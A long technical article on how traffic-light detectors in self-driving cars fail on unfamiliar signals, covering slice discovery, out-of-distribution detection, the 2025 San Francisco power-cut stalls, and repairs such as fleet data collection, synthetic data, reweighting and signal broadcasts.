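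A plausible name can still be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of 20 images to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought an object detector was failing. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description. They counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than usual:

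| Source of the 20 images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Errors picked at random | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 images were correct just 60% of the time, about the same as the rest. A group can consist entirely of snowy stop signs even though the detector reads most snowy stop signs correctly. The three students who saw each group all gave it the same description in only a quarter of cases. Before paying for a winter recording trip, a developer should test the description on new images, as Johnson and colleagues did.

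Newer methods often describe the images first and group them afterwards. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a language model to propose features and tag every image with them, then searches the combinations of tags for low-scoring groups, called error slices. The tags make each group easy to describe, but the search returns far too many groups to read. For one detector of cars and pedestrians, it returned 4,808.

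*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole sentences instead, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model estimates how well each object fits the sentence, and the software keeps the sentence only if errors become more common as the fit improves. The researchers tested this on 21 error patterns that experts had defined for object detectors. On average, 73% of the ten best-matching examples belonged to the right pattern, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD also produced far fewer groups, 102 compared with HiBug2's 3,666. A language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's groups relevant to a known pattern, but only 36% of HiBug2's.

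The groups also helped repair the detector. After Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight in training to bicycles partly hidden by people, the detector's score for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100. Further training on all the bicycle images without the extra weight raised it only to 28.6.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups only the examples that a network got wrong. The network must first predict named features and then use them to choose a label. On four benchmarks with known weak groups, 78% to 100% of the ten most typical examples belonged to the right group.

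This design also helps to explain the errors. If the network gets a feature wrong, such as a lamp's colour, the fault is in recognising that feature. If it gets every feature right but the label wrong, it may have had too few training examples of that combination of features. In one of the benchmarks, the network recognised two handwritten 1s correctly but added them up wrongly when they were not red, because nearly all pairs of 1s in training were red. A red lamp beside a green arrow could cause the same kind of error. However, someone must label the features, and the method can explain errors only in terms of the labelled features.

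### Why slice discovery needs failures to work with

The success rates in these studies depend heavily on which images the software searches. Waterbirds is a benchmark in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. Domino scored 100% on it in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but 53% on an ordinary network in Konforti and colleagues' comparison. Part of the difference probably arose because Konforti's team replaced the official validation images, where bird and background are not linked, with images drawn from the training set. Birds on the "wrong" background were scarcer there, so Domino had fewer failures to group.

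Searching for groups of errors fails when a variation is completely missing from both the training and test images. A Californian test set contains no horizontal signals with red on the right, so the detector makes no errors on them to group. Searching the training images doesn't help either. Networks usually fit those almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out, so they leave few errors to group.

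HiBug2 discards any group with fewer than ten images, since a low score on so few could be chance. In a test set the size of Bosch's (8,334 images), it would therefore exclude any kind of signal that appears in fewer than about 0.12% of the images.

Chen and colleagues tried to get round this by guessing. Their software takes a known error slice and replaces one tag with a similar one, or asks a language model to suggest groups that are likely to be difficult. Scores on the guessed groups were between 7.6% and 64.6% lower than the overall score, so the guesses pointed to real weaknesses. For traffic lights, such a method might change "green arrow at night" to "yellow arrow at night". But it can only use tags on its list, and the developer still needs images of the new group to confirm the guess.

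Slice discovery is therefore most useful after the first recordings in a new country. If a detector makes 300 errors on 2,000 images from Osaka, slice discovery software might show that 200 of them are on horizontal signals in low sun. Someone has to confirm which errors belong together, but this need not take long. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes software that chooses which errors a person should check. On several groups of misclassified toxic comments, it reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available answers about which comments belonged to the group.

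An error slice can come from the difficulty of the task rather than a data gap. Chen and colleagues compared the worst slices of four object detectors and found that 86% overlapped on average, which they attribute to this difficulty. Very small or hidden objects are hard for any detector. But detectors trained on similar data can also share gaps, so a developer should compare systems with different training data before giving up on a slice.

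### Paying people to find confident errors

Developers often have people review the outputs a network is least confident about. As Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains, this misses cases where the network is confident but wrong, which researchers call unknown unknowns. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) traces them to unrepresentative training data and gives the example of white dogs that a classifier confidently mislabels.

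Reviewing confident outputs at random is slow. If one in 500 is wrong and each takes ten seconds to check, a reviewer finds an error about every 83 minutes. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost instead challenged people to look for failures. In one version of the game, described in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018), players searched for websites that would fool a hate-speech classifier. They earned more for worse failures, which discouraged them from submitting borderline cases.

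Players who know how the network works can search more efficiently. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that finds simple rules approximating the network's confident outputs, then shows a worker one rule and asks for an example that breaks it. Given the rule "if the lamp on the left is lit, the signal means stop", a worker in Japan could send an image of a horizontal signal with its left lamp lit, which means go there.

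Unlike slice discovery, this doesn't require the developer to have any images of the failure, but the results depend on who takes part. A hundred players in California would probably find unusual Californian signals, but they might never think of a yellow arrow for streetcars. The players' examples are also a poor basis for estimating an error rate, because they were chosen to make the system fail.

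### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the developer already knows and has:

| Situation | Method | Check before acting on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is known and easy to edit into an image, such as shade or lamp order | Altered images | A few real photographs of the same difference |
| The difference involves movement or timing, such as flashing | Simulator | The same scene on a real road |
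| The system makes unexplained errors on labelled images | Slice discovery | New images that fit the description |
| Nobody knows what differs | People familiar with the place | A count of how often the difference occurs there |

A company preparing for Japan would benefit from starting with the method in the last row. A local driver could mention both the reversed lamp order and the streetcar arrow in a single conversation. The company could then measure the effect of the lamp order with altered images and the effect of the arrow with simulated junctions. Slice discovery can wait until there are recordings from Japanese streets. The company needs a random sample of those recordings to estimate how often the system will fail there, because all four methods are designed to concentrate on difficult cases.

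## Recognising an unfamiliar input during operation

Testing doesn't find every gap in the training data. While driving, a car can still detect an input that falls in one of the remaining gaps if its software calculates a familiarity score for each input and raises an alarm when the score is too low. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. After an alarm, the car can slow down, stop or request help instead of acting on a label that may be wrong.

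### Three familiarity scores

The simplest score is the highest class probability, which is the network's confidence in the label it outputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found this score useful even though networks are overconfident. The paper's network for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but a randomly chosen real digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. This percentage is called the AUROC, and it is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

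Weak label scores can produce as much confidence as strong ones. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a measure that keeps the overall level:

familiarity = ln(e^(score of label 1) + e^(score of label 2) + …)

Energy is the familiarity value with a minus sign, so low energy means a familiar input. In one example, a familiar photo and an unfamiliar photo of a house number had almost the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but familiarity values of 11.19 and 7.11.

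With invented scores, a bluish "go" lamp might compare with an ordinary green one like this:

| | Ordinary green lamp | Bluish lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "green" | 12 | 7 |
| Score for "background" | 4 | 2 |
| Score for "yellow" | 3 | 0 |
| Score for "red" | 2 | −1 |
| Highest class probability | 99.95% | 99.2% |
| Familiarity (negative energy) | 12.0 | 7.0 |

If the developer sets the familiarity threshold at 9, the bluish lamp triggers an alarm. A probability threshold would have to lie between 99.2% and 99.95% to separate these two lamps, and many ordinary lamps that are dim or distant would probably fall below it.

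The remaining score uses the network's internal features, the numbers in the layers before the output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features are from those of the training data:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Average the features for each label, and measure how widely they spread around those averages.
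3. For a new image, calculate the distance from its features to each label's average, in units of that spread. This is the Mahalanobis distance.
4. Raise an alarm if even the nearest average is too far away.

Suppose hue is the only feature. The green lamps average 155 degrees, the bluish shop signs labelled "background" average 220, and the spread is 10. A lamp at 190 degrees is 3.5 spreads from the green average and 3 from the shop-sign average, so it raises an alarm if the threshold is 2. A bluer lamp at 205 degrees is only 1.5 spreads from the shop-sign average, so it raises no alarm and the network labels it "background".

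Lee and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photos. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photos, the highest class probability flagged 32% of unfamiliar photos, which showed house numbers, and the distance flagged 55%. Combining distances from several layers and slightly adjusting each image before scoring it raised the distance's detection rate to 96%.

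None of these scores can be computed for a lamp the detector misses, unless the car has a map of where signals should be and scores that part of the image anyway.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also raises more alarms on familiar ones. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars passes 200 signals per car each day, or 200,000 in all, and 200 of them are of unfamiliar kinds. With invented detection rates, the developer might have these options:

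| Familiar signals accepted | False alarms per day | Unfamiliar signals flagged | Unfamiliar signals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 10,000 | 140 | 60 |
| 99% | about 2,000 | 90 | 110 |
| 99.9% | about 200 | 30 | 170 |

At the 95% setting, only about 1.4% of alarms concern an unfamiliar signal. If a remote assistant needs 30 seconds per alarm, handling them all takes about 84 hours of work a day. The 99.9% setting reduces this to less than two hours but misses 170 of the 200 unfamiliar signals.

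If the same fleet moved to Osaka and 30% of signals there were unfamiliar, the 95% setting would produce about 49,000 alarms a day. The share of signals that raise an alarm would jump from about 5% to about 25%. Even if individual alarms were unreliable, the company could tell from this jump within hours that its cars were not ready for the city.

A car also scores many video frames of each signal, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. Waiting for several low scores in a row prevents some false alarms but delays real ones, and at 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres each second. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore treats the problem as detecting when a stream of prediction errors changes. It measures the delay before an alarm and the average time between false alarms.

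### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Most image benchmarks set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts. This miss rate, called FPR95, can differ sharply between detectors with similar AUROCs. In Liu and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10, scoring inputs by energy instead of highest class probability cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33%, while the AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

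*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, counts the false alarms a detector raises when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. For one of the benchmark's nine kinds of anomaly, the detector with the better AUROC raised more false alarms. Developers should therefore compare detectors at the threshold the cars will use.

Results depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, a 2026 paper on vision-language detectors, reports that a system familiar with everyday objects and animals had a miss rate of 18% on photos of textures and 61% on NINCO, a set of unseen classes that are harder to tell from the familiar ones. A foreign traffic light is probably closer to the NINCO images. Progress on the standard tests is now gradual. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution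 Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) improved on earlier methods by 1.63% in average AUROC and 2.30% in miss rate.

The best detector also depends on how the developer trained the network. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tried 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, which had the same design and training images but different training methods. No detector was best for every version. Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to the level of the standard version, then declined slightly among more accurate versions. A developer who retrains a network to close a gap should therefore test the detector again, even if the network's accuracy has risen.

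Most of these benchmarks test new kinds of object, whereas a bluish lamp is a familiar kind with a changed appearance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes its comparison of standard detectors on changed appearance as the first comprehensive one. It is also less clear what a detector should do with such inputs, because if the network still labels the lamp "green", an alarm only causes a delay.

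*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measured how well detectors could flag new kinds of object while accepting familiar kinds whose appearance had changed. The Energy detector had an AUROC of 59.4%, not far above guessing. The paper's own method reached 79.6% but processes only about one image per second, and its faster version scored 68.3%. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) similarly found that detectors often flagged familiar classes in satellite images as unfamiliar after their appearance changed.

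### Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores cannot fix these problems. Highest class probability and energy both come from a network trained only to choose among its labels. A familiar image that contains two objects can get a low probability because two labels fit it equally well. An unfamiliar image can get a high probability if it has the features that separate one label from another. Across 14 networks, scores of this type missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

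Distance scores have a related weakness, because training does not push a network to keep differences that its labels don't require. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photos of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the distance score had an AUROC of 53.7%. For larger networks, they trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with this advantage, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not fully separate the two on the difficult sets.

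They also examined several proposed remedies:

- **Training the network to give uncertain outputs on a collection of unfamiliar images.** This improved detection on most benchmarks but cut accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance by more than 10%.
- **Adding an "unseen" label.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "unseen", recognised bottles and cans as unseen but not hamsters and mice.
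- **Comparing several networks and treating disagreement as a warning.** As the familiar training data grow, the networks agree more, even on inputs that none of them has learned.

The objection is weaker for some appearance gaps. If a network ignores the difference between green and bluish green, it won't flag the bluish lamp as unfamiliar, but it will still label the lamp correctly. Missing an unfamiliar input is harmful when that input resembles something with a different label, as the 205-degree lamp resembles a shop sign.

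A score can also be useful without measuring unfamiliarity, because an incorrect label matters more to a driver than its cause. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, highest class probability separated correct from incorrect labels on familiar images with an AUROC of 84.75%. Other scores depend less on whether the label is correct. One based on statistical patterns across the network's layers separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of about 89.7%, whether or not the network had labelled the familiar ones correctly. This is evidence that not all detectors simply measure doubt about the label, although the problem of overlapping features remains.

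*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. The basic difficulty is that the training data contain only familiar examples. Suppose green lamps at home have hues from 140 to 170 degrees, while the unfamiliar signals are at 190 in one foreign country and 165 in another. The same training data produce the same detector for both countries, and a detector that accepts home lamps at 165 must also accept foreign signals at that hue.

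Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their theorems may not hold in practice. Learning theory often requires a single number of training examples that is enough in every possible case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if that number can vary from case to case. Even then, a developer may not know how many examples a particular country requires.

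### Why a rule gap raises no alarm

All these scores depend only on the image, so identical images get the same score. If a yellow arrow in Hiroshima looks the same as one in California, it gets a familiar signal's score even though it means something different. Changing the threshold can't help, because any setting that flags the Japanese arrow also flags the American one.

A green arrow beside a red light is harder to recognise as unfamiliar. If the network never encountered the pair in training, the whole signal might get a low familiarity score. But software that crops and scores each lamp separately would find both familiar and miss that the combination is new.

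The car needs information from outside the image to detect a rule gap. The simplest source is its location. The developer can list the countries or regions whose signal rules the team has checked, and set the car to drive itself only in those places.

### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing down gives the car time to collect clearer images or wait for an answer. A car that raises an alarm 120 metres before a junction reaches it in under nine seconds at 50 km/h, but in about 22 seconds at 20 km/h. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a scene, so the car will often have to stop as well. Stopping at the line before a signal the car is unsure about is usually safe, but stopping in the middle of a junction can block an ambulance.

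Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote assistants, and that the safety of the arrangement depends on four conditions:

- **The car requests help when it needs it.** This is a hard technical problem because of overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.
- **The assistant understands the situation.** The live view may not be enough. For example, the assistant may have to review earlier video to learn whether the car passed a "road closed" sign.
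- **The assistant has the time and the controls to resolve it.** Some companies may not let assistants move a car remotely, for safety reasons.
- **The company keeps the assistants' mistakes rare.** If an assistant wrongly reports a red light as green, the car can't be expected to correct the error before it accelerates. Koopman calls for training, qualification and monitoring.

Better familiarity scores help only with the first of these. An assistant who doesn't know Japan's streetcar rule could see a clear image of a yellow arrow and still tell the car to go.

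### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car would still sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

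*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials cited Waymo data showing 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stoppages as cars.

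Someone had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the state regulator in January that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

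The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A moderate increase in requests for their help can turn short waits into long ones. As a hypothetical example, if all 70 were available and each request took two minutes, they could answer 35 requests a minute. With 30 requests arriving each minute, cars would hardly wait. With 45, the queue would grow by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a new request would wait almost nine minutes.

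Waymo's cars had instructions for intersections with dark signals and crossed thousands of them, so missing training data is not the main explanation. According to Fortune (2025), Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. The requests for help worked as Waymo intended, but there were too many at once. A daily average like the one in the fleet example would not have predicted this, because cars facing the same unusual condition request help at the same time.

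Stopped cars also made the problem worse by blocking one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately.

Waymo has since changed its software to allow it to notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut. Wang reports that cars that receive the notice can cross dark junctions without asking for confirmation. This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check at those junctions. The change does not address a surge in requests with a different cause, such as a flood or an earthquake.

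A company can also take the whole fleet off the road. Waymo did so during the power cut, but only after the backlog had formed, partly because its policy was to let passengers finish their trips. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there again in November 2026, when several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

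## Choosing a repair

Waymo could change how its cars cross dark junctions by updating instructions they already had, but a developer whose system never learned a variation has more to do. The developer can collect real examples, make synthetic ones, give existing examples more weight, start from a more broadly trained model, add another source of information, or keep the car away from the variation. These options differ in cost and speed, and some can't close certain gaps.

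### Telling a fleet what to send back

Real examples are the safest repair for an appearance gap, because they show the variation as the car's camera records it, including details that nobody thought to list. They are hard to find because a fleet films far more than it can upload. The developer therefore sends each car a small program, often called a trigger, that saves a short clip when certain conditions hold. People check and label the clips, then the developer retrains the network and sends the new version to the cars.

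A trigger that uses the existing detector to find bluish lamps will miss the same lamps the detector misses. Comparing sources that should agree works better. The car could save a clip whenever its map shows a signal, the human driver crosses without stopping, and the detector reports no green light. To find arrows beside a red light, it could save a clip whenever the driver turns while the detector reports red. That trigger would also catch people running red lights, so someone has to check each clip before it becomes a training example.

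Checking takes time even with a good trigger. In the earlier example of a fleet that passes 200,000 signals a day, suppose the trigger catches 80% of the 200 unfamiliar ones but also fires on 0.5% of the others. The trigger then sends back 160 useful clips and about 1,000 useless ones. A person who spends ten seconds on each clip needs a little over three hours to sort a day's clips.

Companies collect data on foreign signals in the countries that use them. According to Waymo, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu have operated Waymo's cars in Tokyo since April 2025 to gather data. In Osaka, the taxi operator newmo has ride-share drivers record the roads during their normal work, News On Japan reported in June 2026 (*AI-Powered Ride-Share Data Collection Begins in Osaka for Self-Driving Taxis*).

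A developer can also start with someone else's recordings. NVIDIA offers a dataset that it says contains 1,727 hours from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. That averages about 41 minutes per city, which may be enough to show what the ordinary signals look like but is unlikely to include many rare combinations.

### Wayve's moves beyond Britain

The most detailed public figures on how much local data a system needs for a new country come from Wayve, a British company that trains one large network to drive in many places. Wayve produced all of these figures itself, and UKTN (2025) notes that the improvement reported in Japan was measured on the company's internal metric.

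| Country | Local training data | Result, according to Wayve |
|---|---|---|
| United States | none | well below the British level |
| United States | 100 hours | five times better |
| United States | 500 hours, over eight weeks | close to the British level |
| Germany | none | three times better than the first American tests |
| Japan | 1% of the data, after one month | twice as good |
| Japan | 2% of the data, after three months | consistent with the other countries |

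The figure for American driving hours comes from Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, which reprints Wayve's press release, and from EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. The new data covered right turns on red, four-way stops and merging onto freeways, so the 500 hours repaired rule gaps as well as appearance gaps. EV Magazine adds that the last 400 hours "led to a 40X improvement". This could be the total improvement since the start, in which case those hours made the system eight times better, or it could come on top of the earlier fivefold gain, for a total of 200 times.

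The German result supports training on several countries, but Wayve's network had already learned from American data to drive on the right, as cars do in Germany. The German roads in the test may also have been easier.

The Japanese percentages can't be converted into hours without knowing the total. One per cent of 10,000 hours is 100 hours, but one per cent of 100,000 is 1,000. EVMagz, a trade-news site, also lists gains of up to 275% in Japan and 150% in Britain after Wayve had optimised its global model. If both gains cover the same period, the system became up to 3.75 times as good in Japan and 2.5 times as good in Britain. General improvements could then account for much of the Japanese gain, and local data for a factor of about 1.5.

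Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that a single model drove in 90 cities on three continents without fine-tuning for any region. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities (about 13) and only sparse partner data from another 47%. But its own cars had already filmed in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. Yokohama may have been new to the model, but its traffic signals follow the same rules as Tokyo's. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, has since put the count at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, with training data from over 70 countries.

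People supervised the 10,000 hours of driving in the 90 cities. Wayve's rides on the Uber app in London, which Wayve (2026) announced on 3 September, are also supervised. News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) reports that a safety driver stays in the car and that trials in Tokyo are due by the end of 2026. The published gains are for driving as a whole, so a system could improve at merging, stay poor at arrows and still show a gain.

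But a few hundred hours is a plausible amount for a first repair. Polley and colleagues' traffic-light detector also improved sharply in Karlsruhe after training on images from a few local drives.

### Synthetic examples

*HelloWorld* (2026), a driving simulator built on a video generator, points out that driving recordings contain only the traffic and routes that cars encountered. Synthetic images can supply the missing cases, and they come with labels because the developer specifies what they should contain. *TL-GAN* (2022) generated sequences of traffic lights in a chosen colour, together with boxes marking the lamp and its housing. The images improved recognition, especially of rare light states, but the method could not yet draw arrows. TigAug's gains from retraining came from simpler edits to existing images.

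Newer systems generate whole driving videos. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, describe one from NVIDIA that works in four steps:

1. Software draws the lanes, vehicles and other labelled objects of a real scene as a plain layout.
2. A language model rewrites the scene's description for other weather or another time of day.
3. A video generator turns the layout and the new description into realistic film from one or more cameras.
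4. A vision-language model rejects clips with visible faults, about 3% of the total.

The layout stays the same, so the labels for lanes and vehicles do too. But the layout shows traffic lights only as boxes, so a developer would have to check that each light in the finished video is still the right colour.

The researchers trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with and without synthetic ones, and measured its F-value on separate real clips:

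| Test clips | Real training clips only | Best result with synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.532 | 0.566 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.573 |

Simple image editing achieved almost half of the video generator's gain, raising the score for all conditions to 0.548. The gain from generated video also shrank as real data grew. In fog, it fell from 9.4% with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000. For an object detector that used six cameras, adding as many synthetic clips as real ones slightly lowered one of the main scores, from 0.221 to 0.219.

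Synthetic clips helped more where Ren and colleagues aimed them at a known weakness. Their data contained too few scenes with pedestrians and cyclists and too few sharp left turns, so they made synthetic versions, amounting to at most 2% of the training set. The average error in the car's predicted path fell by about 11% near pedestrians and cyclists and 7% on sharp left turns, but hardly changed overall.

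Some of the gains credited to synthetic data in earlier studies came from longer training. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that researchers often trained a detector on synthetic data and then on real data, but compared it with one trained for half as long on real data alone. When the detector using only real data was trained for as long as the other, it reached a mean average precision of 0.384, compared with 0.354 to 0.381 for five earlier methods that added synthetic data.

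Zeng and colleagues then inserted three-dimensional models of objects into 420 real scenes, equal to about 1.5% of the real training examples. This raised the score from 0.345 to 0.361 with the shorter training, but only from 0.384 to 0.387 with the longer one. A developer checking whether synthetic data helped should therefore give both detectors the same amount of training.

All these scores come from recorded clips, and there is less evidence from real roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) trained driving software in simulators built from human driving and used it in a real driver-assistance product. It covers steering, so it does not show whether training on simulated signals makes a car better at obeying real ones. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), few simulator-trained driving systems have reached real vehicles, partly because many rely on a perfect overhead view that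 no camera can supply.

Generators can have gaps in their training data too. *ReSim* (2025) notes that driving simulators usually learn from skilled driving, which makes it hard for them to recognise bad driving. Its developers added video from an older simulator in which the car steered and changed speed at random. A generator trained on almost no streetcar arrows needs similar additions before it can be used to make examples of them.

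### Colour changes that make labels false

Developers often shift the colours of training images at random so that a network learns not to depend on them. Most objects can keep the same label, because a cat with a slight orange tint is still a cat. But a traffic light's label depends on its colour, so a shift can make the label wrong.

Suppose the software shifts every hue by a random amount of up to 72 degrees in either direction. With the hue ranges of the simple classifier described earlier, the results are:

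| Original lamp | Hues after the shift | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Red, at 0° | 288° to 72° | 10% now look yellow but have the label "red" |
| Yellow, at 45° | 333° to 117° | 14% now look red but have the label "yellow" |
| Green, at 155° | 83° to 227° | 19% now match the shop signs but have the label "green" |

The yellow lamps are the most dangerous, because they teach the network that a red light may mean yellow.

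Limiting hue shifts to 20 degrees would keep red and yellow lamps distinguishable and make some green lamps usefully bluish. But it could also shift a shop sign from 200 degrees to 180, still labelled "background". The network would then learn to treat that hue as background, even though some foreign "go" lamps have it. It's safer to shift only the green lamps, and only towards shades that occur on real signals.

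Two other common tricks need the same care. Turning some images grey leaves position as the main clue, which encourages the top-lamp shortcut. Mirroring an image turns a left arrow into a right arrow, so the label has to change too. With that correction, mirroring can be useful because it turns an American horizontal signal, with red on the left, into one with red on the right, as in Japan.

### Giving rare examples more weight

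If the training set contains a few examples of a variation, the developer can make each of them count for more. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all examples. Group DRO sorts the examples into groups and reduces the error of whichever group is worst:

ordinary training: minimise the average error over all examples

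group DRO: minimise the largest of the groups' average errors

Suppose a network has a 1% error on 9,900 vertical signals and a 40% error on 100 horizontal ones. Its average error is only 1.39%, so ordinary training, which minimizes the average, can reduce it only slightly further. Group DRO minimizes the error of the worst group, so it puts nearly all the weight on the horizontal signals.

The method cannot help a group with no examples. It has no average error to reduce for that group, and a weight of 1,000 on zero images adds nothing to training. The group is also missing from the comparison, so the worst-case score may be good even though the car will fail in Osaka.

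Very small groups are also a problem for reweighting. Twenty turquoise lamps, each given a weight of 50, count as much as 1,000 ordinary lamps, but the network can memorise all twenty without learning what turquoise lamps have in common. Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks needed strong limits on how closely they fitted the training data before group DRO improved their worst results on new examples. Reweighting suits cases like the partly hidden bicycles in the GH-ESD study, where the training set already had varied examples that only needed different weights.

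### Starting from a broadly trained model

A model trained on a huge general collection may already have learned something about a variation that the developer's own data lack. How much it has learned depends on how often the thing occurred there. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared the frequency of concepts in pretraining data with how well models handled them without further training. It found the same pattern in all 16 of its plots:

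performance ≈ a + b × log(number of examples)

Each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If a model gets 40% of cases right after 1,000 examples of a concept and 50% after 10,000, it needs about 100,000 to reach 60%. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for the similarity between the pretraining and test images, and when they used entirely synthetic pretraining data.

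Collecting more data from the same sources would add captioned examples of rare signals slowly. Photos of Japanese streets are common on the web, but few captions are likely to mention that red is on the right or that the yellow arrow is for streetcars.

However, the finding concerns models used without fine-tuning, and a developer would normally fine-tune the model on driving images. CLIP did best on held-out countries in the traffic-sign tests only after fine-tuning. Broad pretraining is therefore a good starting point and may reduce the number of local images needed, but it doesn't justify collecting none.

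### Maps and signals that broadcast their state

A second source of information can make up for what the camera's network has not learned. A map can show where each signal is and which lanes it controls, but not which lamp is lit. Kanazawa University tested its software with and without a map on its flashing-signal recordings, which cover 108 signals. The software recognised steady blue and red signals every time in both cases. For flashing signals, the map raised accuracy only from 57.1% to 60.3%.

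Some Japanese traffic signals broadcast their state by radio. *Utilization of Road Traffic Environment Data in Automated Driving*, from the government research programme SIP-adus, describes trials on the Tokyo waterfront that built on an existing service for human drivers. A roadside unit sends the signal's current colour and the number of seconds until it changes. The car receives this information even when a truck, a curve or sun glare hides the lamp. Knowing the timing in advance also helps the car avoid being too close to stop but too far away to cross when the light turns yellow.

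The need for a repair is greatest in low sun. Kanazawa University's camera software identified the state of the signal lamps at a junction with an F-value of 0.946 in normal light. The F-value dropped to 0.874 when the sun was behind the signal, and to 0.495 when it was behind the car and shining onto the signal's lenses.

For automated driving, the broadcast must match the lamp to within 300 milliseconds, the time a car at 50 km/h takes to travel about four metres. The developers also added equipment that compares the broadcast with the lamp actually lit and warns vehicles of any mismatch. Signals that change for an emergency vehicle or when a pedestrian presses a button are harder to handle, because the time until they change is less predictable.

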